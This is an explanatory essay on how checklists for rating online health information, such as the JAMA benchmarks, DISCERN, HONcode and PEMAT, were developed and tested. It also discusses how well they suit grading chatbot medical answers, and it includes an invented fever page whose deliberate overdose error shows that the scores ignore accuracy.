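# Lessons from thirty years of judging online health information for grading AI medical answers

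## What was judged on the web, and what is judged now?

Since the mid-1990s, doctors, medical journals, charities and government agencies have tried to help the public tell good health information on the web from bad. They wrote checklists and codes of conduct, and awarded seals, which are logos showing that a third party has approved a site. Search companies chose which pages to show first. Most of the schemes closed or stayed small (HONcode, the best-known seal, ended in 2022). Researchers have since used several of the old checklists to grade medical answers from chatbots, which use large language models to generate an answer for each user. How well the checklists suit this task depends on what they originally measured and how closely a generated answer resembles a web page.

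### Why doctors began to worry

Before the web, most medical information reached the public through doctors, editors or journal reviewers. The web let anyone publish without them. In *The Internet's challenge to health care provision*, an editorial for the medical journal BMJ, Coiera (1996) predicted a clash between a free market in information and a controlled market in health care. One concern was the quality of information, which already varied a good deal. Another was professional territory, since health workers would no longer be the only suppliers of health information. Coiera also expected that in some areas a larger share of patients than of doctors would be online. At one Californian clinic, 46% of patients had email in 1994, most of them at work. Patients were already using discussion groups to share their experiences, which Coiera counted as a benefit.

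In June 1997, Impicciatore and colleagues published a BMJ survey of the quality of web advice to parents on managing a child's fever at home. Fever is a good test case because it is common and the basic advice is standard. The team compared 41 pages with the recommendations in a reputable textbook, and only four followed them closely. The pages broadly agreed on paracetamol, and their most common errors were about sponging the child and taking the temperature. Some recommended aspirin, which puts a feverish child at risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain.

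Many researchers repeated the exercise with other conditions. A 2002 BMJ editorial, *The quality of health information on the internet*, cited a colleague's count of at least 80 studies with similar findings and said nobody needed more convincing. It added that quality varied about as widely on the web as in other media. A survey of web pages alone cannot show that parents were worse off online than they had been with magazines and relatives.

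Wyatt (1997) pointed out two other weaknesses of the fever survey in *Measuring quality and impact of the world wide web*, a commentary printed alongside it. One was that the survey marked pages against a textbook. Textbooks often disagree with up-to-date systematic reviews, so a page could depart from the textbook and be right. Wyatt wanted graders to compare pages with the best available evidence, which for a treatment usually means a meta-analysis of randomised trials. But even a good standard changes over time. Current guidelines on childhood fever put the child's comfort ahead of lowering the temperature, according to *The Relationship Between Parents’ E-Health Literacy and Their Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices* (2026), so a page that was all about lowering the temperature would lose marks today that an older marking scheme might have given it.

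The sample was also weak, because nobody knew which of the 41 pages a parent would have found, and the misleading ones might never have come up in a real search. Wyatt proposed first finding out which sites typical users reach, then grading those.

### Provenance and content

Two months before the fever survey, Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997) proposed in *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, an editorial in the American medical journal JAMA, that every medical site should state who wrote the material, what sources it rests on, who owns or sponsors the site, and when the material was posted. These are provenance criteria, which concern where information comes from, whereas content criteria concern whether the information is accurate, complete and balanced.

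A health page can pass every provenance check and still give bad advice. For example, a page on childhood fever could have a named paediatrician at the top, a recent date, a list of references and a clear statement of funding, yet recommend giving the child aspirin. An anonymous, undated page with correct advice on paracetamol would fail all of these checks.

Provenance criteria were still useful because a reader with no medical training can look for a name and a date in under a minute, whereas checking the content takes expertise and an agreed standard. They also help reveal commercial interests, which an anonymous author can hide. A reader who knows that a drug company paid for a page can discount it accordingly. Wyatt accepted all this and thought the JAMA proposals would make the web more valuable, but objected that an accountable author can still be wrong. Most doctors, Wyatt argued,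 would recommend a site to a patient only if its content seemed good enough, and some would also want to know whether people could find their way around it and whether it helped anyone. In 1997, however, Wyatt knew of no published trial of the web's effect on clinical practice.

### Reliability and validity

Any scheme for scoring health information, whichever kind of criteria it uses, has to meet two standards from the science of measurement, reliability and validity. Wyatt described reliability as whether a measurement stays the same across similar people, or in the same person on two occasions. For a checklist, the most important form is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different people give the same item the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure.

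A modern example of the reliability problem comes from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations on which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models against criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. This is only about a third below the roughly 35% expected if two people had marked criteria as met at random, at the physicians' overall rate of 77%. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few harsh markers do not explain the disagreement. The physicians mostly agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed on borderline ones.

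High agreement between raters doesn't show that a score is valid. Two people recording the date on a web page will almost always write down the same thing, so the measurement is very reliable. But the date can mislead as a measure of whether the medical information is current because, as Wyatt noted, the material may already have been out of date when it was posted.

### How many people now ask a chatbot

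The best independent figures come from the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults that the Pew Research Center ran in June 2026. Pew gave respondents eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% said at least one applied to them. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

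In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. But chatbots still ranked behind health professionals and search engines as a source of health information in KFF's March 2026 poll. In an October 2025 Pew survey that PBS reported, about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% from health care providers.

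OpenAI's own counts are worldwide and much larger. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026), it reported that more than 300 million people a week ask health-related questions. It had reported over 230 million in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and again in June. The June figure was probably January's repeated, so these figures don't show that use rose by 70 million in five weeks. At least the earlier figures include "wellness" questions, and outsiders cannot check how OpenAI decides which questions to count. Even heavily discounted, the numbers are very large. Many of these people, like the parents in the fever survey, are asking about someone else. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

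Among the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. But Wyatt warned in 1997 that satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal problems of comprehension, because people who have misunderstood something often don't know it. KFF found that 44% of adults were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot.

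### A web page and a generated answer

The fever surveyors could assume that a web page would stay the same, so two graders could read the same text and a sceptic could check their marks later. Now suppose a parent in 2026 tells a chatbot that their child has a temperature of 39°C and asks what to do.

The reply is for that parent, and it depends on what the parent typed. If the child is four and playing happily, advice on fluids and paracetamol may be all that is needed. If the child is eight weeks old, a fever calls for urgent medical assessment, and the same reassuring reply would be dangerous. A web page has to cover both children, so a grader can fault it for leaving one out. A grader who sees only the chatbot's reply cannot tell whether it was right, and even with the question in hand there is room for argument over what the model should have assumed or asked. Borgohain and Mariathas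 found signs of this in the HealthBench data. Where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high as where there was no such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. (The effect is solid but modest, explaining only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.)

The input may also include more than what the user typed. Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records and data from their phone's health app. With their permission, the model can use their medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation. It can also use memories from earlier chats. Two people can therefore type the same sentence and get different advice, and the difference may or may not be justified. OpenAI cautions that a connected record may still list a medicine the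 patient has stopped taking.

A web page stays the same until someone edits it, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It builds its reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the wording varies and sometimes the advice does too. Companies also replace the models. The free version of ChatGPT got one new model in March 2026 and another in May, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI uses automated monitors to flag possible factual problems in health answers, and by the company's account the share of answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so it is unclear how common the problems were. But if the drop was anywhere near that large, even a careful grading of the March model no longer described the product by June.

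A company trained the model, but no person wrote this reply or read it before the parent did. Some chatbots search the web and attach links, which give the reply sources of a kind, though the links may be different on the next attempt. Without a search, the model generates the reply from patterns it learned from a very large body of text, and there is no list of references behind any given sentence. The reply also has no useful date, because the time at the top of the chat shows only when the words appeared, not how old the medical knowledge in them is.

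Finally, almost nobody but the user sees a chatbot's answer. The company's monitors may scan it, but outside researchers will not come across it unless the user shares it. A web page was public, so a doctor who noticed an error could write to the owner.

### What has become easier

In some respects the grader's job has improved since 1997. The fever survey covered a small sample of pages from a web with too many publishers for anyone to grade them all. Health answers from chatbots come mostly from a few companies. A January 2026 survey cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* found that 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini. Correcting a widespread error on the web meant persuading site owners one by one, but a company that retrains its model can improve or worsen the answers for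 all its users at once.

Testing has become cheap as well. Anyone with a modest budget can put thousands of medical questions to a model, repeat them a month later, and vary one detail at a time, such as the child's age, to see whether the advice changes when it should. Grading the replies is the slow part, but the companies can afford it. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for it. Outsiders can also use this work when a company releases the data. The analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas drew on 60,896 individual physician judgments, which two researchers could hardly have collected themselves.

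Wyatt's complaint about the sample still partly applies. Graders now have a good idea of which chatbots people use, which is more than the fever surveyors knew about web pages, but they mostly don't know what people write to them. A tester who writes "my eight-week-old has a temperature of 39°C" has already included the most important detail, which a frightened parent might leave out. The chatbot companies have the real conversations, and outside graders generally have to make up their own.

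## How were health web pages rated?

Raters of health web pages rarely had the time or expertise to check every medical claim, so most of their tools covered things anyone could see on the page, such as an author's name, a date, a reference list or a sentence about side effects. The tools range from a single overall grade to checklists with dozens of questions, and researchers still use several of them.

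### The JAMA benchmarks

Silberg and colleagues set out their four criteria in a two-page editorial, as a standard for publishers to meet. The criteria are authorship (including credentials and affiliations), attribution (sources and any copyright information), disclosure (ownership, funding, advertising and conflicts of interest) and currency (the dates of posting and of any updates). Other researchers later turned them into a score, usually with one point for each criterion a page satisfies, and called them the JAMA benchmarks.

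Günzerodt, Garber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of internet resources on pediatric neurosurgery for caregivers*, scored 275 English and German pages this way. The average was 2.6 points out of 4, and only 54 pages got full marks from both raters. Pages from universities and medical centres had a median score of 2, compared with 3 for medical news sites. The raters recorded only totals, so we can't tell which benchmarks the hospitals missed. Hospitals may well leave out the author's name because they think their own is enough.

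Raters have to decide what meets each benchmark, even though the benchmarks look objective. *An infodemiology study on exploring the quality and reliability of colorectal cancer immunotherapy information* accepted a "team" as an author, with or without credentials. Seven of its 17 websites met that definition, but a stricter rater would have failed the two that named only a team. Dates can also mislead raters. Kamel Boulos, Roudsari and colleagues (2001) warned in *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources* that a script can produce a false "last updated" date.

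Some researchers also give the totals labels that overstate what the benchmarks measure. *Informational Quality of YouTube Content on Partial Meniscectomy Remains Inadequate* graded videos about a knee operation and labelled a score of 4 "completely sufficient information". A video could score 4 by giving its maker, sources, funding and date, even if it never mentioned the risks of the operation.

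### DISCERN

DISCERN is much longer, and about half of it covers a page's information about treatment. A team led from the University of Oxford developed it in the late 1990s to help patients judge written information about treatment choices. The British Library and the National Health Service funded the work.

The team began with a panel that included hospital specialists, GPs, members of patients' groups, a health journalist and a medical publisher. The panel analysed a random sample of patient information on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, three conditions for which the evidence on treatment varied in strength. This analysis led to draft questions, which the panel tried on new material and the team then revised. In the final test, 15 health information providers and 13 members of self-help groups used the questions on leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations.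 *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) defines a publication as any written document on treatment choices for patients, such as a book, leaflet, factsheet or article. The questions were later used to rate web pages too.

The first eight questions cover whether a reader can trust the publication, which the handbook calls reliability (different from inter-rater reliability). Questions 9 to 15 cover the details of treatment, and question 16 is an overall rating. Raters answer each question on a scale from 1, a definite no, to 5, a definite yes, and use their own judgement for the scores in between.

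| No. | Question, shortened | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the aims clear? | An opening that sets out the subject, the scope and the intended readers |
| 2 | Does it achieve them? | Everything the opening promised |
| 3 | Is it relevant? | Advice that suits the reader's needs and circumstances |
| 4 | Are the sources clear? | References in the text that lead to full details at the end |
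| 5 | Are the dates clear? | A date for every source the publication acknowledges |
| 6 | Is it balanced? | A fair account that draws on more than one source |
| 7 | Does it point to further help? | Full details of another organisation or publication |
| 8 | Does it mention uncertainty? | A clear reference to doubt about treatment |
| 9 | How does each treatment work? | An explanation for every treatment described |
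| 10 | What are the benefits? | At least one benefit for every treatment described |
| 11 | What are the risks? | At least one risk for every treatment described |
| 12 | What if the patient has no treatment? | At least one clear risk or benefit of going without |
| 13 | How does treatment affect quality of life? | A clear reference to daily life for any of the treatments |
| 14 | Is there a choice? | A very clear indication that other treatments may exist |
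| 15 | Does it support shared decisions? | Specific points to raise with a doctor or family |
| 16 | How good is it overall? | A 4 or 5 on most of the other questions |

Some of these questions are easy to satisfy. For question 11, the handbook gives full marks to "Side-effects include dizziness, muscle pain and insomnia." The score doesn't depend on how common the side effects are or whether the author left out a worse one, because a rater could only find that out by checking other sources. Questions 4 and 5 are harder. References were rare in patient leaflets, and Charnock thought it very unlikely that many publications would do well on either question. The online version, University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire*, also accepts links as a way of checking the sources.

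Charnock acknowledges that readers cannot use DISCERN to judge whether information is accurate, which is its main limitation. The team chose instead to look for common causes of inaccuracy, such as old or one-sided information and claims with no traceable source.

#### Totals and bands

The handbook has no total score. After answering the first 15 questions, a rater is supposed to give an "intuitive summary" as question 16. The guide suggests a 5 if most of the answers were 4 or above, a 3 if high and low answers were about equally common or most were in the middle, and a 1 if most were 2 or below.

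Researchers later began adding up the answers to get a total between 16 and 80. Günzerodt and colleagues used five bands, which they credit to earlier users. A total of up to 26 is very poor, up to 38 poor, up to 50 fair and up to 62 good, and anything higher is excellent. Other studies use different cut-offs. *Evaluation of the scope, quality, and health literacy demand*, a study of web pages on anal cancer, counts totals up to 56 as fair, so a page with 54 points is fair there but would be good under the scheme Günzerodt and colleagues used. *Assessing the Readability and Quality of Online Patient Information*, a study of web pages on a respiratory disease, left out question 16 but kept the usual cut-offs, although the maximum had fallen to 75. Leaving out that question would lower a page with a 4 on every question from 64 points, which is excellent, to 60, which is good.

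Adding up the scores also gives every question the same weight. A page that leaves out all the risks of a drug loses four points, as does one that leaves out its effect on daily life. Skipped questions also complicate the total. The handbook tells raters to skip question 2 when a publication has no clear aims, and to drop any question that makes no sense for the topic (such as the one about going without treatment, in a leaflet on labour and birth). Raters can allow for skipped questions when they give the overall rating in question 16, but someone adding up points has to invent a rule for them.

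#### How well raters agreed

The developers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting gives partial credit for close ratings, so a 4 and a 5 count as better agreement than a 1 and a 5. The team's journal article, *DISCERN* (1999), reports a kappa for the overall rating of 0.53 among the expert panel, 0.40 among information providers and 0.23 among self-help group members.

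These figures are hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that users "independently reached very similar conclusions" about overall quality. The testers closest to the patients DISCERN was meant to help had a kappa of only 0.23, which is low agreement. The article concluded that experienced users could separate good publications from bad ones and that patients would do better with training. Later results from trained or expert raters are mostly higher. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* reports a kappa of 0.53 and cites 0.59 for a German study and 0.85 for a Brazilian one.

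Researchers have also changed the DISCERN questions. *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* cut them to six, and the short total correlated at 0.84 with the full one. Günzerodt and colleagues used a version called DISCERN Plus, which replaces the seven treatment questions with others about the condition, including when to contact a doctor. These suit a general page about a disease, but the new version no longer covers the benefits of treatment or whether the patient has a choice. The team acknowledged that it has not been formally validated and treated the bands as exploratory. Medical news sites had the lowest median DISCERN Plus score of any group, although they had scored higher than the hospitals on the JAMA benchmarks. The team did not test these differences for significance.

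### The HONcode principles

The HONcode was a set of promises by the owner of a whole site, whereas DISCERN grades a single publication. The version in Health On the Net's *The HONcode in brief* dates from April 1997 and has eight principles:

1. Authority: only medically qualified people give advice, unless the site clearly says otherwise.
2. Complementarity: the information supports the patient's relationship with their doctor and does not replace it.
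3. Privacy: the site keeps visitors' personal data confidential and at least meets the legal requirements.
4. Attribution: pages give references where appropriate, with links if possible, and clinical pages show when someone last modified them.
5. Justifiability: balanced evidence supports any claim about the benefits or performance of a treatment or product.
6. Transparency: the site presents information clearly and gives a contact address.
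7. Financial disclosure: the site names its funders.
8. Advertising policy: the site says whether advertising pays for it, and visitors can tell the adverts from the rest.

Principles 1, 4 and 7 overlap heavily with the JAMA benchmarks. Principles 2, 3 and 8 are about how a business treats its visitors, which neither the benchmarks nor DISCERN covers in detail. Privacy, for example, matters far more on a site that collects people's symptoms than in a leaflet.

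Principle 5 of the HONcode comes closest to a content criterion. But it applies only to claims about benefits, not to advice on how much of a drug to take, and it refers to principle 4 for the form of the evidence. Kamel Boulos and colleagues write in their review that the HONcode does not rate the accuracy, validity or appropriateness of the information. Principle 1 has a large exception, since anyone may give medical advice if the site discloses that they are unqualified.

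### EQIP, PEMAT and the Global Quality Score

DISCERN leaves out layout, graphics and ease of reading, on the grounds that plenty had already been written about them. Two later tools included them.

EQIP, short for Ensuring Quality Information for Patients, appeared in 2004 as an alternative to DISCERN. According to *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German*, EQIP's developers worked in a children's care setting, so the tool considers what parents need to know, and it covers design and language as well as content. The basic version has 20 questions. *Patient Information Websites About Medically Induced Second-Trimester Abortions* explains that a yes earns one point, a partly half a point and a no nothing, and the rater converts the total to a percentage of the maximum. A page with 10 yeses, 6 partlys and 4 noes would score 13 out of 20, or 65%. A longer version has 36 criteria,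 which *Written patient information materials used in general practices* divides into 18 on content, 6 on identifying details such as funding and sources, and 12 on structure.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, commissioned the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which gives separate percentage scores for understandability and actionability. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines material as understandable if people of varying backgrounds and levels of health literacy can process and explain its key messages, and as actionable if they can identify what to do. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability. Raters check, for example, whether the text uses everyday language, defines its medical terms, requires no arithmetic and breaks an action into explicit steps.

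A rater agrees or disagrees with each item, and should agree only if the material meets it at least 80% of the time. Items that don't apply drop out of the calculation, which handles them more neatly than a DISCERN total does. In AHRQ's example, a leaflet that meets 12 items, fails 3 and has one that doesn't apply scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. The instructions also tell raters to ignore what they already know about the subject. That makes sense for testing whether a newcomer could follow the text, but it means a pharmacist has to overlook a wrong dose. AHRQ warns that very understandable material can be inaccurate, and recommends adding other assessments.

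The Global Quality Score is a single grade from 1 to 5, given without a checklist. A 1 means poor quality and unlikely to be of use to patients, a 3 means somewhat useful but missing important topics, and a 5 means excellent quality and flow. Nothing in these descriptions stops raters from using their own knowledge, so a doctor may well mark a page down for an error. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether the doctor objected to a dangerous claim or to clumsy writing.

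### Readability scores

A computer can produce a readability score in a moment, because most of the formulas need only the length of the words and sentences. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and 60 to 70 is roughly plain English. A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its score is 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 59.6. Cutting the average sentence to 10 words would add about 10 points.

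The formula doesn't measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence would turn the passage into nonsense but leave the score at 59.6. It also counts familiar long words as difficult and obscure short ones as easy, which is one reason AHRQ says that readability formulas can mislead and are no substitute for PEMAT.

### An invented page about fever

Suppose a hospital publishes a page on childhood fever. The page is invented for this example, and the main text reads:

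> Most fevers in young children pass within a few days without treatment. Paracetamol can ease your child's discomfort, but too much of it damages the liver. At age one, the dose is one 5 ml spoonful of infant syrup, up to four times a day. Nobody is sure whether lowering a fever helps a child to recover sooner. Your doctor or pharmacist can advise you if you are unsure.

The page names the paediatrician who wrote it, gives her post at the hospital, and is dated March 2026. It lists two dated references at the bottom but doesn't cite them in the text. It has no statement about funding.

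Suppose an editing mistake changes the dose on the page to "ten 5 ml spoonfuls". At the usual British strength for infants, 120 mg in 5 ml, a parent who followed this could give a one-year-old 4,800 mg of paracetamol in a day, which is more than the adult daily limit of 4,000 mg.

| Measure | Reason for the score | One spoonful | Ten spoonfuls |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA benchmarks | Everything except disclosure | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
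| DISCERN 4, sources | References at the end, none in the text | 3 | 3 |
| DISCERN 5, dates | Both references have dates | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 8, uncertainty | Doubt about the value of lowering a fever | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 10, benefits | Paracetamol eases discomfort | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 11, risks | Too much damages the liver | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 12, no treatment | Most fevers pass anyway | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 13, quality of life | Nothing on the subject | 1 | 1 |
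| Flesch Reading Ease | 68 words, 5 sentences, 102 syllables | 66.1 | 66.1 |

None of the scores changes. The Flesch score stays the same because "one" and "ten" have one syllable each and "spoonfuls" has as many as "spoonful". Replacing "paracetamol" with the brand name Calpol would raise the score by nearly four points. If the hospital added a line about its funding to the page with the overdose, that page would score 4 on the JAMA benchmarks, higher than the safe version. The handbook tells raters to use all the DISCERN questions together, so the selection here only illustrates the marking rules.

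An expert rater might still catch the error. One hint for DISCERN question 3 is whether the recommendations are "realistic or appropriate", and a paediatrician who noticed the dose could give a low mark there and on question 16. But those marks would depend on knowledge that DISCERN's designers meant raters not to need. A parent using DISCERN as intended would have no reason to mark either version down, and might be reassured by the warning about the liver.

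Good provenance could also help indirectly. If the page had put a reference next to the dose, a worried parent could have checked the reference and found the mistake. The score records only that the reference is there. Publishers who are careful about references may also be careful about doses. If so, high scores would go with accurate information on real pages, even though the tools never test for accuracy.

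### Ninety-eight web awards

DISCERN was unusual in having a handbook and published figures on agreement between raters. Many health sites in the 1990s displayed badges from rating schemes that offered much less. Jadad and Gagliardi began counting these schemes in 1997 and reported 47 of them in JAMA in 1998. Of these, 14 described how they were developed, 5 gave instructions for use, and none reported inter-rater reliability or validity.

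California Healthline's *HEALTH INFORMATION*, a news report from the day of publication, quoted their doubt about "whether they should exist in the first place". They also suspected that users might never notice the ratings or might ignore them.

Gagliardi and Jadad repeated their search for rating instruments in 2001 and reported the results in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information* (2002). Only 9 of the original 47 still worked as rating instruments, and three of those, including Dr Webster's website of the day, did not reveal their criteria. The search also found 51 new instruments, bringing the total to 98. For 11 of the new ones, the badge was still on display but the website of the organisation behind it had gone. Another 35 had a working website that gave no criteria. The remaining five described their criteria, but none reported any test of reliability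 or validity.

At most 11 of the 98 were still running and open about their criteria. Visitors to a health site could not easily tell this, because a badge looks the same whether or not anyone still maintains the rating. Even Healthfinder, the US health department's guide to health websites, displayed many of these awards, although it chose its own content by a detailed and rigorous process. The BMJ editorial published with the second count, *The quality of health information on the internet*, suggested that researchers could usefully stop producing unproved instruments.

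The instruments for rating health web pages never settled on a common set of criteria. The Health Improvement Institute and Consumer WebWatch's *A Report on the Evaluation of Criteria Sets for Assessing Health Web Sites*, from a project that began in 2003, broke 22 published sets into 115 criteria and sorted them into nine domains. *What Do Evaluation Instruments Tell Us* (Breckons, Jones and colleagues, 2008) found that DISCERN covered five of the nine domains, the HONcode four and the JAMA benchmarks three.

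Breckons and colleagues also tested 12 instruments, with between 4 and 43 questions each, on 12 websites about complementary medicine and breast cancer. They had chosen only instruments that a person with no subject knowledge could apply using the site alone. Ten of the 12 produced broadly similar rankings, and the site at the bottom of the combined ranking made exaggerated claims for alternative cancer treatments. The HONcode criteria were one of the two exceptions. They placed Cancerbackup, a well-known British cancer charity, level with a company selling herbal medicines to people with cancer.

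## Did highly rated pages contain accurate information?

In May 2002, JAMA published a systematic review of 79 studies on the quality of health information on the web. Together, the studies had evaluated 5,941 sites and 1,329 individual pages. Quality was a problem according to 55 of the studies (70%), while 17 were neutral and 7 were positive. The positive studies tended to have weaker methods for finding and evaluating pages.

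But the studies judged "quality" by 86 different criteria, including accuracy, completeness, readability, design and disclosures, so one team might fail a site for dangerous advice and another for not naming its funders. The reviewers found that conclusions varied widely with the methods, rigour, criteria and topic. A tally of these verdicts can't show whether a page that does well on a checklist is likely to be accurate. That requires scoring the same pages separately for checklist features and medical accuracy, then comparing the scores, as a few teams did.

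### Signs a reader can see

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, looked again at web pages about children's fever. They found 100 pages through Yahoo, AltaVista and Google, marked each one using a scheme based on authoritative sources, and sorted the pages into "more accurate" and "less accurate". They also recorded which of the commonly recommended signs of quality each page had.

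Accuracy was associated with the HONcode logo, an organisation's web domain and a copyright notice, but not with a named author or an author with medical credentials. Pages that carried advertising or were not current were no less accurate than other pages. This is a problem for the JAMA benchmarks, because authorship and currency make up half of them.

The copyright notice is an odd sign to find on the list because it can't make advice on paracetamol any better. Presumably, organisations that remember to add one are also more careful about their medicine. A sign like this stops working once people start relying on it. Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* that a site's owner can claim copyright without changing any of the health information.

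*Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (Kunst, Groot and colleagues, 2002) compared 121 sites with published guidelines on a wider range of subjects: chronic lung disease, ankle sprains, emergency contraception, heavy periods and female sterilisation. Sites tended to score higher for accuracy if they gave their sources, a date, or some indication of how strong the evidence was, but the correlations were slight or at best moderate. Giving a source was unlikely to correlate more strongly with accuracy, because 93% of the sites did it.

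A larger study of breast cancer pages appeared in the journal Cancer in 2008. The researchers ran 15 searches on five search engines and checked the resulting 343 pages against 15 quality criteria. Two clinicians independently assessed the pages' accuracy. The team found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of the pages (5.2%). No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified those pages. Pages that met more criteria were slightly less likely to contain errors, but the number of criteria met explained only 1.6% of the variation (r² = 0.016).

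That figure makes the criteria look somewhat worse than they were. When almost every page is free of errors, even a very good predictor gets a low r². If the totals followed a bell curve, r² could not have been much above 0.23, even if the 18 faulty pages had the 18 lowest totals. The published correlation implies that faulty pages scored, on average, a little over half a standard deviation lower than sound ones. If a reader compared a faulty page with a sound one and guessed that the page with the lower total was faulty, they would be right about two times in three. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough for choosing cancer information.

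Walji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the breast cancer study, had already tested 15 criteria on websites about herbal remedies, with worse results. They took 150 sites from the first page of results for searches on ginseng and cancer, ginkgo and memory loss, and St John's wort and depression. Reviewers with clinical training looked for statements that could cause physical harm, such as advice to take too much of a herb or use it instead of conventional treatment. The reviewers read copies without names or logos, so that a familiar brand could not influence them.

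Walji and colleagues found harmful statements on 38 of the sites (25%), and none of the criteria identified these sites. Such statements appeared on 27% of the sites that named an author and 25% of those that did not. They even seemed more common on sites that met either of two other criteria. They appeared on 31% of the sites with clear sources, compared with 14% of the others, and on five of the nine sites that described an editorial review process. The team thought these two results might be due to chance. They probably were, because the team ran 44 statistical tests, and about two should cross the usual threshold by chance alone.

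### Where the scores did better

The best evidence for DISCERN comes from depression sites. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) scored 24 of these sites against a treatment guideline from Oxford, giving each site one point for every recommendation it correctly endorsed, out of 20. Two other health professionals then rated the sites with DISCERN, as did three people with a history of depression but no professional experience in mental health or research.

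The professionals' DISCERN totals had a correlation of 0.80 with the guideline scores, and the lay raters' totals had a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect match). These correlations are much stronger than any from the tests of single criteria. The lay raters' result is also direct evidence on whether people without medical training can use the tool, but there were only three of them, and they were paid research assistants with the handbook in front of them. A correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and Griffiths and Christensen warned that it would cause sites to be misclassified in both directions.

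The results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. Question 5, on dates, had the weakest association with the guideline score, at 0.37 for professionals and 0.18 for lay raters, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Question 3, on relevance, had the strongest, at 0.88 and 0.68. The question includes a hint about realistic recommendations, which lets raters use what they already know about the subject. So DISCERN seems to have worked best where raters came closest to giving their own opinion of the content.

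Other studies of DISCERN mostly had similar results. Griffiths and Christensen cite three earlier studies that compared experts' DISCERN ratings with scientific quality. Two, including one of their own, found a significant association, and the third found no clear relationship. Khazaal et al. (2012), in *HON label and DISCERN as content quality indicators of health-related websites*, reported that DISCERN had relatively high specificity, meaning sites with poor content seldom got a good score. The evidence on the HONcode seal is less clear. The seal was associated with accuracy on the fever pages, but *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web* describes the findings on sites with the seal as mixed.

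Scores for depression sites also varied with who ran them. Sites owned by organisations averaged 6.1 points out of 20 against the guideline, compared with 1.5 for those owned by individuals. Sites with an editorial board averaged 7.7, compared with 2.2 for those without. An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression* (2000), had found the same two advantages. Sites with a disclaimer also scored much higher (7.0 against 1.2), probably because organisations are more likely to have one. Griffiths and Christensen had too few sites (24) to separate these effects.

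Commercial interest was a poor guide to a page's accuracy, though readers have good reasons to want to know who paid for it. Depression sites that promoted products scored about the same as those that did not. Among the herb sites, 18% of those selling products made harmful statements, compared with 34% of those selling nothing, though the difference did not meet the team's strict test for significance. However, *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages*, a systematic review, found that commercial sites were generally less accurate than non-profit ones.

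Links from other sites are harder for a reader to see, but they predicted accuracy fairly well. *Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome* (Frické, Fallis and colleagues, 2005) tested 29 possible signs of accuracy on 116 sites about this condition, a trapped nerve at the wrist. Orthopaedic surgeons judged the content. Accurate sites tended to have many links from elsewhere and a high rating on the Google toolbar, which Google based on the number and importance of those links. Unbiased presentation was also a good sign, but medical credentials again were not. On the depression sites, Google's rating correlated at 0.59 with the guideline score, almost as high as the lay raters' DISCERN totals, and took a few seconds to look up.

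However, links were not a reliable sign of accuracy on every topic. In the fever study, Fallis and Frické also counted links and treated more than 1,000 as "many". Just under half of the sites had that many, but this was not among the three signs that went with accuracy.

### Why the results differ

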